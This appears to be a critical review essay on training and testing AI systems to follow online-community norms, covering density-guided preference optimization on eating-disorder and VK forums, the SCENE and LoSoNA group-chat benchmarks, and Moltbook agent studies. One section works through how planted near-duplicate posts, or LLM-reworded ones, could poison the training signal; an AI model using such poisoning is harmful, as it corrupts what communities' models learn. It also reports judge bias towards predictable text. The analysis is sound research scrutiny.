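ComPO needs pairs of replies to the same question, with enough votes to show which one members preferred. Many communities can't supply these. A small support forum may have no voting, and asking its members to rate replies about their own illness could do harm. Gerard and Volkova designed density-guided response optimization (DGRO) for such communities. It replaces the votes with the assumption that members will prefer a reply that resembles what people there have usually written in similar situations. DGRO's value therefore depends on how often what members usually write matches what they approve of.

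### From old replies to preference pairs

DGRO starts from an archive of messages and their replies. Gerard and Volkova treat the replies as accepted by the community. An encoder turns each context (a post or the conversation so far) and each reply into an embedding.

For a given context, the system finds the 150 most similar contexts in the archive and collects the replies that members wrote there. It then scores a candidate reply by how densely those old replies cluster around it. The method is called kernel density estimation:

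$$\log p(x\mid h,c)=\log\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}K_\sigma(x,x_j)\Big]+\text{constant},\qquad K_\sigma(x,x_j)=\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

- $x$ is the embedding of the candidate reply, $h$ the context and $c$ the community.
- $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the embeddings of the old replies from the $k$ most similar contexts, with $k=150$.
- $\lVert x-x_j\rVert$ is the distance between the candidate and an old reply.
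- $K_\sigma$ is the kernel. It equals 1 when the two coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
- $\sigma$, the bandwidth, sets how quickly it falls. Gerard and Volkova derive it from the median distance in the data.
- The constant is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one scores higher.

Suppose someone in a peer-support forum writes "I failed the exam", and the system compares two possible responses with three old replies instead of 150, using a bandwidth of 1. A few words of comfort lie at distances 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from the old replies. The kernel values are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.32, which average 0.60, so the log density is about −0.50. A joke lies at distances 2, 2.5 and 3. Its kernel values are 0.14, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.063, so its log density is about −2.76. The system marks the comfort as preferred and the joke as dispreferred, and DPO trains on the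 pair as if members had voted.

Nobody has to rate anything, but the formula also has no term for reactions, so an old reply with a thousand likes counts as much as one with none. Gerard and Volkova list upvotes, likes, reposts and replies as the acceptance signals in their communities, but give no minimum a reply must reach to enter the pool.

### Predicting Reddit votes without using them

Gerard and Volkova tested whether density tracks preference in communities where the preferences were known. They used the Stanford dataset of Reddit comment pairs, which is also the source of ComPO's time rule. They put all the replies from the training set into the reference pool, both winners and losers, and removed the vote information. For each pair in the test set, they checked whether the comment with the higher density had also won the vote.

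They compared this local density with three alternatives. Global density ignored the context and used 1,000 random replies from the same subreddit. A nearest-neighbour method looked up the 150 most similar contexts and predicted their most common preference label. The supervised model was trained on the votes themselves. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| Subreddit | Nearest neighbours | Global density | Local density | Supervised model |
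|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| r/askbaking | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/askculinary | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| r/askhistorians | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/changemyview | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Local density did better than guessing in all seven subreddits. It averaged 0.64 and the supervised model 0.72, so density achieved a little under two thirds of the supervised model's improvement over guessing. That is a good result for a method that uses no vote data. Swapping in two other encoders changed the figures by no more than 0.02.

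The results for individual subreddits are less certain than they look. For r/asksocialscience, the paper gives a margin of error of 0.01, but the test set has only 188 pairs, so sampling alone should produce a margin of about 0.07. In r/askhistorians, the gap between local density and the supervised model is about three pairs out of 164. The results table also omits two subreddits that the description of the experiment lists as tested, r/legaladvice and r/explainlikeimfive, and includes four that the description doesn't mention.

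Gerard and Volkova conclude from the nearest-neighbour results that finding similar situations isn't enough and that the distribution of the replies matters, but this baseline probably couldn't have worked. According to Stanford's description of the dataset, a label records only whether comment A or comment B won, and the dataset's creators shuffled which comment was A. The labels on similar questions therefore don't help predict which comment won in a new pair. A fairer baseline would have measured the distance from each candidate to its single closest old reply.

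Global density is the more useful comparison. The text describes it as near chance, which is true for r/askculinary but not for r/askhr, where it scored 0.68. Context seems to matter little in r/askhr. The local method came within 5% of its best accuracy there with only 50 training pairs. It normally consults 150 contexts, so with 50 it can hardly have been selecting the relevant ones. Perhaps good answers to workplace questions are similar whatever the question. In r/asksciencefiction, where people ask about the inner logic of fictional worlds, global density was useless, but local density reached 0.65.

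In the next experiment, Gerard and Volkova used density instead of votes to label pairs of comments, then used DPO to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model from 2023, on those pairs. They measured how often the model gave the winning comment in unseen pairs a higher average probability per token (a word or part of one). They report that it recovered a substantial fraction of ordinary DPO's accuracy, and four other small models came within 0.6 percentage points of Pythia's result. But they plot accuracy as a percentage of what ordinary DPO achieved, which makes the results look stronger. If ordinary DPO were right 65% of the time, a model that guessed at random would score 77% on that scale.

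### Whether typical replies are preferred replies

Gerard and Volkova call their central premise the acceptance–preference correspondence. In its formal version, the reply with the highest density is also the one the community would like best. The Reddit test supports only the weaker claim that the more typical of two comments wins the vote somewhat more often than not. It doesn't show that the most typical comment is the best one, yet training pushes the model toward the most typical replies.

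The reference pool makes the premise harder to test because it held preferred and non-preferred comments without their labels. Reversing the result of every vote in the training data would therefore leave all the density scores unchanged. The scores measure typicality, meaning how close a reply is to what people there usually write. They reflect approval only if members tend to write what they approve of, or if disapproved replies have already disappeared from the archive.

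The Reddit data can't show whether the second condition holds. Stanford set a two-point minimum, so even the losing comment in each pair had been upvoted by somebody. The dataset's creators also chose well-moderated subreddits and warn that the data isn't suitable for learning what is toxic. Gerard and Volkova argue that rejected content falls in sparse regions, away from accepted content, but this test compared popular comments with slightly less popular ones. A developer worried about a bot breaking the rules would want to see the density of comments that moderators had removed.

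Typicality and approval are likely to overlap. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters still tended to find a response more helpful if a language model assigned its wording a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the well-known psychological tendency to like what is easy to process. This preference helps DGRO predict votes, but it also means that a typical reply can be preferred without being more useful.

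The overlap depends on what kind of similarity the encoder measures. In *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, Tran and Ostendorf (2016) compared discussion threads in eight subreddits with each subreddit's usual style and topics. Threads closer to the local style tended to get more votes in all eight (correlations of 0.13 to 0.53). Threads closer to the usual topics did not, and in r/fitness they tended to get fewer (−0.31). The study used whole threads rather than replies and measured similarity relative to other subreddits. Even so, it suggests a problem for DGRO, whose encoder represents mainly meaning. A reply could score well for covering the usual topics even if members dislike its tone.

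Members can also approve of uncommon qualities. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) analysed posts from 100 subreddits, controlling for the author's reputation and the time of posting. Posts that were one standard deviation more readable had about 40% higher odds of a high score, while posts whose share of sentences that were questions was one standard deviation higher had about 30% lower odds. In a subreddit where most posts are muddled and full of questions, such a post is typical but still less likely to score highly than a clearer one with fewer questions.

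### The answer from agreement strength

Gerard and Volkova offer evidence that density reflects the community's judgement rather than merely favouring certain kinds of reply. They sorted the Reddit pairs by how decisively one comment had won, measured as the ratio of the two scores, and found that density was more accurate where the win was more decisive. Across all seven subreddits the correlation was 0.48, and in r/asksciencefiction it was 0.90. (They report a statistically significant correlation in five subreddits, but their own p-values show only four.) They argue that a fixed bias unrelated to the community's judgement would be just as accurate on close votes as on decisive ones.

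This rules out less than it seems to, because any feature weakly linked with votes, such as length, will predict landslides better than narrow wins. Winning and losing comments differ more on that feature, on average, when the margin is larger. If the feature had a correlation of 0.3 with the margin of victory, and both followed bell curves, it would pick the winner about 56% of the time when the margin was half a standard deviation and 74% when it was two. Stanford's dataset card states that strong preferences are generally easier to predict than weak ones, and therefore recommends that everyone who uses the data report accuracy by score ratio.

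The trend therefore shows that density is related to votes, which was already clear because it predicted them better than chance. It doesn't show whether members voted for a comment because it met a local standard or because it was longer, more familiar or easier to read. The difference between local and global density is better evidence, because it suggests that votes depend on how typical a comment is for the situation, not just for the subreddit. But this still doesn't show that members voted for typical comments because they met a local standard.

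A more direct test would be to build one reference pool from winning comments and another from losing ones, then compare how well each predicts votes. If both did equally well, density would be measuring what people write, whether or not others like it. If the winners' pool did clearly better, the votes would contain information about approval that typicality misses, and would be worth using wherever they exist.

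### Eating-disorder and conflict forums

Gerard and Volkova then applied DGRO where nobody had labelled preferences. They used posts from eating-disorder support communities on Reddit (about 9.2 million), specialised forums (1.6 million) and Twitter (43,000). Clinical experts helped select the data. To test the method in another language, they added about 8.3 million posts from communities on VK, Russia's largest social network, that collect and discuss material about an ongoing conflict.

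For each community, the researchers compared a Pythia model trained with DGRO against three others: an off-the-shelf model, the same kind of model with examples of community posts in its prompt, and one fine-tuned on the community's text. Three LLMs (GPT-5-nano, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash) judged the replies on relevance to the context and on authenticity, meaning how much a reply sounded like that community. Each LLM judged every comparison three times, with the order of the replies shuffled.

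| Community | Beats off-the-shelf model | Beats examples in the prompt | Beats fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The last column matters most, because the fine-tuned model had learned from the same posts. DGRO's advantage there is small, and for one community it is uncertain. According to the text, DGRO beat fine-tuning in 58.8% of comparisons on the Reddit eating-disorder data, with a p-value below 0.001, but the table lists 53.8%. With the table's margin of error of 3.1 points, 58.8% would fit that p-value and 53.8% would give one of about 0.02, so the table may well be wrong. DGRO's lead over fine-tuning was largest in that community if 58.8% is correct, and smallest if 53.8% is.

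A published example gives some idea of what the judges saw. In it, someone writes that they are about to binge. The fine-tuned model's reply contains two nearly identical statements of sympathy for how the person feels. The DGRO model's reply acknowledges that such moments are hard, mentions the person's progress and suggests pausing to work out what they need. The DGRO reply is clearly better, though much of the difference is that it doesn't repeat itself.

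### How far the judges can be trusted

To check the LLM judges, Gerard and Volkova asked three experts per community to compare replies to 50 examples. The experts agreed with each other moderately, at 0.46 out of a possible 1. The LLM judges' combined verdict matched the expert majority 78% of the time, which is respectable for such a subjective question.

The experts, however, compared a model's reply with one that a member had written, whereas the win rates in the table come from comparing two models' replies. Telling a small model from a person is easier than telling two versions of the same small model apart, so 78% may be too high for the comparison with fine-tuning. The paper's abstract says that domain experts preferred DGRO's replies to those of the other methods, but the paper's figures for the experts cover only how far they agreed, not how often they chose DGRO.

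Random mistakes by the judges would pull the win rates towards 50% and hide some of DGRO's advantage. A shared preference for typical text would inflate DGRO's win rates, because DGRO trains a model to write such text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) summarises earlier evidence that LLM judges favour text they find easy to predict. In the paper's own experiment with short stories, judges from one family of small models favoured the more predictable story by about 2.6 percentage points on an average pair, while judges from another family showed no such preference. Further training barely changed this, but it made judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories.

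A bias of that size would matter for a 3.8-point lead but wouldn't account for the 7.6-point lead in the specialised forums. The judges in the DGRO study were larger commercial models reading forum replies, so their bias could be larger or smaller. Gerard and Volkova could estimate it by checking whether the judges still favoured DGRO when both replies were equally predictable.

None of the judges had to say whether a reply would help the person who received it.

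### Rare replies that members value

Density depends on how many old replies lie near a candidate, so a rare kind of reply scores badly however much members appreciate it. Suppose that 140 of the 150 old replies offer comfort and ten urge the person to see a doctor, and that each reply is a distance of 0.5 from others of its kind and 3 from those of the other kind. With a bandwidth of 1, a new comforting reply has a log density of about −0.19, and a new reply recommending a doctor has one of about −2.67. DGRO would rank the comforting reply higher even if the ten replies about doctors were the forum's most upvoted.

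Dissent is useful in most groups because few people voice it, and its absence from an archive doesn't prove that members reject it. *Opponents and proponents of the war in Ukraine in Russian social media* (2023) reports that courts fined or imprisoned many Russians for posts, comments and even likes on VK, and that many opposition users left the network years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A density estimate would treat the resulting lack of criticism as evidence that criticism doesn't belong there, even if half of the remaining readers privately agreed with the critics.

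Preference training can then make a rare reply rarer still. Zhang and colleagues show that if raters reward typicality as well as quality, the trained model follows

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad \gamma=1+\alpha/\beta$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$ are the reference model and the setting from DPO, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of reply $y$, and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters put on typicality. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1. If two replies are equally good and the reference model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, the trained model gives them 69% and 31% when $\gamma=2$.

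The formula doesn't apply exactly to DGRO, because it concerns what is typical for the reference model, while DGRO rewards what is typical for a community. But DGRO creates the same kind of pressure towards typical replies, and typicality is its entire signal. In a plot by Gerard and Volkova, DGRO's replies to one forum are spread out among real ones. They warn against drawing quantitative conclusions from the plot, and they don't report a measure of how varied the replies were.

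### Contexts with few similar replies

When no old reply is close to any candidate, density still ranks the candidates, but the ranking means little. Gerard and Volkova give an example from an eating-disorder community. A member argued that semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, is not necessarily unsafe from a compounding pharmacy, which mixes its own version. Another member, apparently a doctor, replied that nobody can guarantee that such versions are safe because nobody knows where the ingredients come from.

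The system ranked two generated replies. One, written as if by a pharmacist, asked whether there was a shortage. The other, a definition of the keto diet, scored higher. Both were poor replies, but the definition was irrelevant to the question, and DPO would have trained the model towards it.

DPO receives only the order of the two replies, not their scores, so this pair influences training as much as one in which the better reply is obvious. A developer could discard pairs in which both replies fall below a minimum density. That would prevent the worst errors but leave the model without guidance on unusual questions, which in a health forum may be the dangerous ones. The doctor's objection, an example of valuable dissent, could have provided that guidance.

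### Manipulating what counts as accepted

Gerard and Volkova warn that people who coordinate their posts or votes could poison the signal. If the formula doesn't use votes, posting is the more effective attack. Attackers have an advantage because they can paste nearly the same text repeatedly, while real members express the same advice in many different ways.

Suppose a genuine piece of advice is at a distance of 1 from other genuine replies, the attacker's messages are 0.1 from each other, and the two groups are 3 apart. With a bandwidth of 1, each genuine reply adds 0.61 to the score of the genuine advice, while each planted message adds 0.995 to the score of the attacker's version. The attacker's version then scores higher once 57 of the 150 old replies are planted, even though 93 real members disagree with it.

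A community's size gives it little protection against this attack. DGRO uses 150 contexts whether the archive holds ten thousand posts or nine million, so an attacker interested in one drug or one politician needs only to dominate the discussions closest to that subject. Removing near-duplicates would weaken the simplest version of the attack, but it would do less against someone who used a language model to reword each message. It might also delete the stock phrases that mark a real community's style.

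Even without an attacker, the archive could become skewed. If a DGRO model posts in the community it learned from and the developer later updates the archive, the new data will include the model's typical replies and make similar replies look even more typical. A single prolific member could have the same effect. Limiting how much any one account contributes would help with both problems.

### Harmful norms and the conditions for use

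Like plain fine-tuning on eating-disorder posts, DGRO reproduces harmful norms by design, as Gerard and Volkova acknowledge. It also adds a step that trains the model away from replies that are unusual in the community. In a group that praises fasting, those could include advice to get treatment. Any correction has to happen outside DGRO, for example by filtering the archive before training or checking replies before anyone sees them. Either way, someone has to decide which of the community's norms the model shouldn't follow.

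The people who wrote the archived replies are also a selected group. Gerard and Volkova note that silent readers and former members don't contribute to the signal, although a deployed model would affect many of them. In an eating-disorder forum, some former members may have left because they recovered, and their advice would be more useful than most.

Gerard and Volkova caution that acceptance is neither endorsement nor consent, and that DGRO is unsuitable as a general or platform-wide method. They would treat it as a tool for analysis, not one ready to deploy, unless there is governance, community consent and some means of redress. At a minimum, they want developers to be open about how they use a community's data, offer feedback and an opt-out where feasible, watch for drift, and keep people in charge where the stakes are high. They would consult those affected before deploying it for mental-health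 forums.

They also think the method suits stable communities with established norms, plenty of data and values that match the model's purpose. They say explicit human supervision remains necessary where a community is small, polarised, fast-changing or harmful. These limits exclude many of the informal and marginalised groups that they give as the reason for doing without human labels. A large, stable and well-run forum could use DGRO more safely, but it could usually also find twenty members to provide human labels by comparing replies.

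## SCENE and LoSoNA: inferring an unstated norm from a group chat

DGRO uses a large archive before a model writes anything, but someone who joins a group chat usually has only the last few dozen messages and the reactions to their own first messages. Two tests from 2026 put language models in that position. In SCENE, from May, a model joins a simulated chat whose other members follow an unstated norm and react when the model breaks it. In LoSoNA, from June, the model reads a finished transcript and writes one reply. Both tests come from researchers at Humalike, a company whose Product Hunt launch post presents a plugin for agents in personal and group chats.

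### How SCENE sets up a chat

Jacniacki and Bilski build each scenario from five choices: an event, a norm, an opening for the model to act, a type of sanction, and whether another member should break the norm first. The event might be the release of exam results in a course chat, and the opening might be a question that names the model. There are 13 events, 14 norms, seven openings and six sanctions. (The paper reports 21,952 valid combinations, which can't be right, because these lists allow only 15,288 and the validity rules can only remove some.)

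The norms form seven opposing pairs.

| Norm in one group | Opposite norm in another |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge a useful post with a reaction only | Write a proper reply |
| Meet bad news with dark humour | Meet it with support |
| Let the target of an attack respond | Step in as a bystander |
| Answer briefly | Answer with full context |
| Give advice only when someone asks | Offer practical help by default |
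| Mark jokes as jokes | Joke deadpan |
| Use first names | Use titles |

To do well in both groups of a pair, a model has to adjust its behaviour to the chat.

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, first writes each scenario's setting and cast without access to the norm, so the description can't reveal it. It then receives the norm and writes private instructions for three or four simulated members, whom it also plays. The members know the norm but may not state it. When the model under test breaks the norm, they respond in the way the scenario assigns: using corrective emoji, ignoring the message, making an oblique remark, openly naming the breach, changing the subject, or replying with a mocking imitation.

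The model under test sees only the setting, the cast and the chat so far. After every message or emoji from another member, it can write something, add a reaction or do nothing. An episode lasts at most eight turns.

### Measuring repair and adaptation

Gemini 3 Flash then reads the finished transcript as a judge and labels four kinds of event: members demonstrating the norm, the model breaching it, members sanctioning the breach, and the model repairing it. A repair is any move by which the model backs down, such as apologising, retracting or changing its style. For one episode,

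$$\text{repair rate}=\frac{\text{sanctions followed by a repair within one to three turns}}{\text{all sanctions}}$$

If members sanction a model three times and it backs down twice, the rate is 2/3. But the published margins of error fit a simpler count in which each episode is either repaired or not, so a single repair may have been enough for an episode to count as repaired.

The other measure concerns adaptation. Let $X$ be the number of demonstrations before the model's first breach, and let

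$$Y=\frac{\text{breaches after the first one}}{\text{all the model's actions after the first breach}}$$

Suppose members of the friends' chat answer two pieces of bad news with jokes, and the model answers the third with condolences. In its next four actions, it offers condolences once. Then $X$ is 2 and $Y$ is 1/4. Jacniacki and Bilski calculate Spearman's correlation between $X$ and $Y$ over each model's episodes, which compares rankings and ranges from −1 to 1. A negative value means that the model tended to make fewer later mistakes in episodes where it had seen more examples before its first mistake.

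### Repair in 6,000 episodes

The team ran 1,000 episodes with each of six models.

| Model | Repair rate | Correlation between examples and later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Members sanctioned Claude Opus 4.7, the best model, in 547 of its 1,000 episodes and Mistral Medium 3.1, the worst, in 573. Since members sanctioned the model in over 99% of the episodes with a breach, Claude can't have been much better than Mistral at avoiding breaches altogether, but it was much better at responding once members had reacted.

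Only the top two correlations differ clearly from zero, and they are harder to interpret because nobody controlled how many examples a model saw. If a model's usual style happens to suit a norm, its first breach will come late, after many examples, and it will seldom breach again. That would produce a negative correlation without any learning. But the same effect should appear in the other four models, whose correlations are close to zero, so the difference between the groups is probably real. SCENE could support a better test, because the scenarios that called for another member to break the norm first were chosen at random. Jacniacki and Bilski don't report whether models breached less often in those scenarios.

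The repair rate was 80.4% after direct callouts and 61.4% after mocking imitation. Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models often fail to recognise irony as criticism. The gap may also arise because a direct callout names the breach and may prescribe a correction, so a model can repair it by following an instruction, whereas after mockery the model has to infer what was wrong. Both figures are approximate, because the judge found that the sanction matched the assigned type in only 71.6% of episodes with a breach.

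The judge can also be generous in its labels. In one published episode, Claude Opus 4.7 plays an engineer in a group that answers factual questions in a word or a line. A colleague asks whether some tests are passing, Claude replies with a 15-word sentence, and the judge marks a breach. Another colleague then says she will run more tests, which the judge counts as sanctioning Claude by ignoring it. Claude next reports the cause of the bug in an even longer sentence, and the judge marks a repair. Without the labels, the exchange would look like three colleagues fixing a bug. The scenario also called for another member to break the norm before Claude first acted, but no one does so in the transcript.

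An episode with Llama 3.3-70B is more convincing. The group was planning a trip under the same norm, and Llama wrote 11 messages while the others wrote three. It weighed the pros and cons of a cabin, promised to email the owner and offered to set up a shared document for board games. The judge counted four sanctions, which in this scenario were corrective emoji, and no repair. The set-up made talking too much more likely, since each emoji also gave Llama another chance to speak, but Llama could have chosen to stay silent. Effervesce, which also talked too much, was not designed with that option.

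### Defaults that override the local norm

The opposing pairs show what models tend to do by default when they ignore the group. Averaged over the six models, compliance was 99.3% where members used first names and 64.3% where they used titles. Every model complied more often with the first-name norm, by 27 to 44 percentage points. Compliance was also higher where the group expected a written reply (97.1%) than where it expected only a reaction (82.6%), and for full answers (91.3%) than for brief ones (81.7%).

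The tendency towards longer replies fits other evidence, including GPT-4o's unfavourable judgements of short comments in VASTU. The set-up may partly explain the result for names. The published episodes identify the cast by first name only, so a model would have to pick up any titles and surnames from the conversation, which makes formal address harder than casual address even for a model with no preference. Still, a model that calls a professor "Dana" after three colleagues have written "Dr Okafor" has missed something people would expect a newcomer to notice.

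### LoSoNA: one reply to a fixed transcript

In SCENE, two models never face quite the same conversation, because the simulated members react differently each time. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) instead gave eight models the same 38 transcripts. Each transcript has 20 to 34 messages, two or three of which demonstrate the norm, and ends with a message that calls for a reply.

In one transcript, economics students respond to bad exam results by asking a diagnostic question, such as which section went wrong, and never offer sympathy. At the end, a student reports that her mark has dropped from 72 to 45. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by asking whether the detailed marks had changed too. Qwen2.5-72B failed because it began its reply with "That's rough". Other groups answer yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no", name a risk before agreeing to any plan, or refuse to answer basic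 questions and point to the documentation.

The team chose transcripts where a typical assistant's reply would break the norm. Gemini 3 Pro answered the final message of each candidate transcript without seeing the demonstrations. The team discarded the candidate if the answer already followed the norm, and checked the rest by hand. LoSoNA therefore leaves out norms that a typical assistant would follow anyway, so low scores on it don't mean that models break most groups' norms.

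Each model answered under four prompts. The plain prompt asked for the next chat message. The second told the model to reply only to the last message and use the rest for context. The third, on style, also mentioned the group's tone, relationships and "local habits". The fourth added that there might be a repeated local pattern or norm, without specifying it. The team collected three replies per transcript and prompt, and counted the transcript as correct if the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found that at least two followed the norm.

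| Model | Plain prompt | Style prompt | Prompt mentioning a possible norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 47.4% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 44.7% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 34.2% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 26.3% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 34.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 21.1% | 23.7% |
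| Average | 33.2% | 32.2% | 46.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 account for most of the rise in the average. Without them, the average rises only from 30.3% to 33.8%. Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse when the prompt mentioned a norm.

Gemini is the only model whose counts agree fully with the results table. It got 14 of the 38 transcripts right with the plain prompt. When the prompt mentioned a possible norm, it kept all 14 successes and recovered 18 of its 24 failures, which makes 32 of 38, or 84.2%. The counts for Claude Fable 5 (18 successes, 14 recoveries and no losses) also add up to 32, but the reported 81.6% corresponds to 31. That difference of one transcript is small compared with the margin of error, which runs from 68% to 92%. The discrepancy for Qwen2.5-72B is more serious. According to its counts, it fell from 12 correct to 7, but the table has 9 under both prompts.

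### Failing to infer a norm and failing to act on it

A model can fail LoSoNA because it can't infer the norm from the examples, or because it doesn't adapt its reply to them. The fourth prompt helps separate these causes because it doesn't reveal the norm, so Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 must have inferred it from the transcript when they passed with that prompt. In most of their failures with the plain prompt, therefore, they could infer the norm but replied in their usual way because they weren't told that a norm might matter. A general request to fit in wasn't enough, since the style prompt didn't help Claude Fable 5 at all.

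The evidence doesn't show whether the other six models missed the pattern or detected it and still answered in their usual way. Winiarek and colleagues also tried prompts that told models to find earlier messages like the last one and imitate how the group had answered them. They report that such prompts can bring scores close to perfect, though they don't say for which models, so the transcripts contain enough information. One way to tell which happened would be to have each model state the norm as well as write the reply. If a model stated the norm correctly but broke it in the reply, that would suggest it had detected the pattern and still answered in its usual way.

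SCENE and LoSoNA also seem to test somewhat different abilities. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on SCENE, where group members corrected it, but its successor, Opus 4.8, got fewer than half of LoSoNA's transcripts right even with the hint. Claude may have done well on SCENE mostly because it responded well to correction, though the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

Every LoSoNA transcript contains a norm, so a model is never wrong to look for one in this test. For that reason, I would be a little wary of concluding that developers should add a sentence about local norms to their prompts.

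In a real chat, three people might point a colleague to the documentation only because none of them remembers the answer. A model with the same hint might treat that as a rule and stop answering questions. Winiarek and colleagues could measure this risk by adding the hint to their screening versions, which have no demonstrations, and checking whether the replies become stranger.

The transcripts also show members following a pattern, but not what happens to someone who doesn't follow it. Even a careful reader often couldn't tell whether the pattern is an enforced norm or a shared habit. Wynn and colleagues test this distinction in simulated debates.

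### Simulated groups and Gemini judges

Both tests relied heavily on Gemini models. In SCENE, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the scenarios, played the members and judged the results, which could have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro but can't easily explain why Claude came first. In LoSoNA, screening with a Gemini model may have lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with the plain prompt and so exaggerated its improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged its own replies. However, the main pattern held when Claude Opus 4.8 rescored them, and Claude Fable 5 scored almost as well as Gemini under the Gemini judge, so bias in the judge is unlikely to account for the large gains.

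The judge was probably too strict overall. Winiarek and colleagues checked 100 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 85. They found that 38 of the replies followed the norm, while the judge had accepted only 29. They don't report how well people do at the task. With only two or three examples scattered over 27 messages, a person who joined the chat might well say "that's rough" too.

Simulated members are also more consistent than real ones. They broke their own norm in only 2.1% of SCENE's episodes and almost never let the model's breaches pass. Real members often miss breaches, tolerate them from friends or disagree about the rule. Each chat tests one norm, in English, among members with no shared history, whereas a real group has many norms, some of which apply only to certain members. High scores would therefore be weak evidence that a model could fit into a real group, though failures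 are more informative because the setting is simpler.

Humalike has a commercial reason to show that ordinary models handle group chats badly. But it published LoSoNA's 38 scenarios and their norms, so others can check the results, although later models may have trained on them. The published scores cover only models available by June 2026. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, so their age may explain part of the gap between them and Claude and Gemini.

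### Public challenges on Moltbook and Reddit

SCENE prompts the model for its next move after every action by the others, so a model with a breach to repair usually gets the chance. On a real forum, an agent has to come back to the thread. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studied Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. It compared five Moltbook communities, during three weeks in early 2026, with five subreddits on similar topics, and checked whether commenters returned to the thread after a reply challenged them.

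The challenged author came back in 40.9% of cases on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. GPT-5.4 found a repair, meaning that someone then clarified, conceded or offered evidence, in 47.4% of the Reddit cases and 2.4% of the Moltbook ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found fewer repairs on Reddit (22.2%) but a similar share on Moltbook (1.5%). Moltbook's newness doesn't explain the gap, because authors came back in 39.6% of cases during the subreddits' first six months.

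Many of the Moltbook comments counted as challenges probably weren't challenges. They were flagged by a search for phrases such as "that's wrong" and "source?". When GPT-5.4 checked a sample of flagged comments, it confirmed 66% of those from Reddit but only 22% of those from Moltbook. In the paper's example of an ignored challenge, one agent praises a post about intelligence and values, and another lists three implications for ethical AI. The first implication begins with "Stop", which is on the search list, but the reply reads more like agreement. But even if every returning author was answering a real challenge, correcting for the false ones would raise Moltbook's rate only to about 5%.

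Among 100 Moltbook cases with clearer challenge phrases, the challenged agent returned to comment in nine, and GPT-5.4 classified five of those nine as real repair. Zhang and colleagues also had four models reply to invented challenges. GPT-5.4 used a phrase such as "fair point" or "to clarify" in 40.9% of replies when shown the challenge and 7.8% when told only that someone had responded. The rate was 7.3% when it was shown a neutral comment of the same length, so the increase came from the disagreement rather than the extra text.

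Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the gap comes from the platform's design. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that models can repair when they see the objection and have to answer. The models had to reply in every condition, whereas on Moltbook the usual failure was not replying. The agents' software may never have shown them the challenge, or they may have read it and not responded. A developer can rule out the first cause by showing the agent every reply to its messages.

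Moltbook's agents object when others break a community's norms. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 148,000 of them over a month in which machine-readable posts for trading a token made up 57% of all posts. In communities devoted to other subjects, 305 of the 886 posts that discussed these token posts complained about them. But the complaints were separate posts rather than replies to the offenders, and only 2.9% of the pairs of agents that interacted commented on each other. An offending agent would have had to happen upon a complaint to learn from it.

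## The community debate experiment: telling enforced norms from habits

When members react badly to an agent's message, the agent has to work out which part they objected to. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell treat this as part of normative competence, which they define as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviours and adjust later actions accordingly. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, tried to measure this ability directly. They placed a newcomer model in a group of models that shared their reasoning only with those that followed an unstated rule. In the most important tests, some members also had habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomer copied these along with the rule.

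### Forty-eight arbitrary norms

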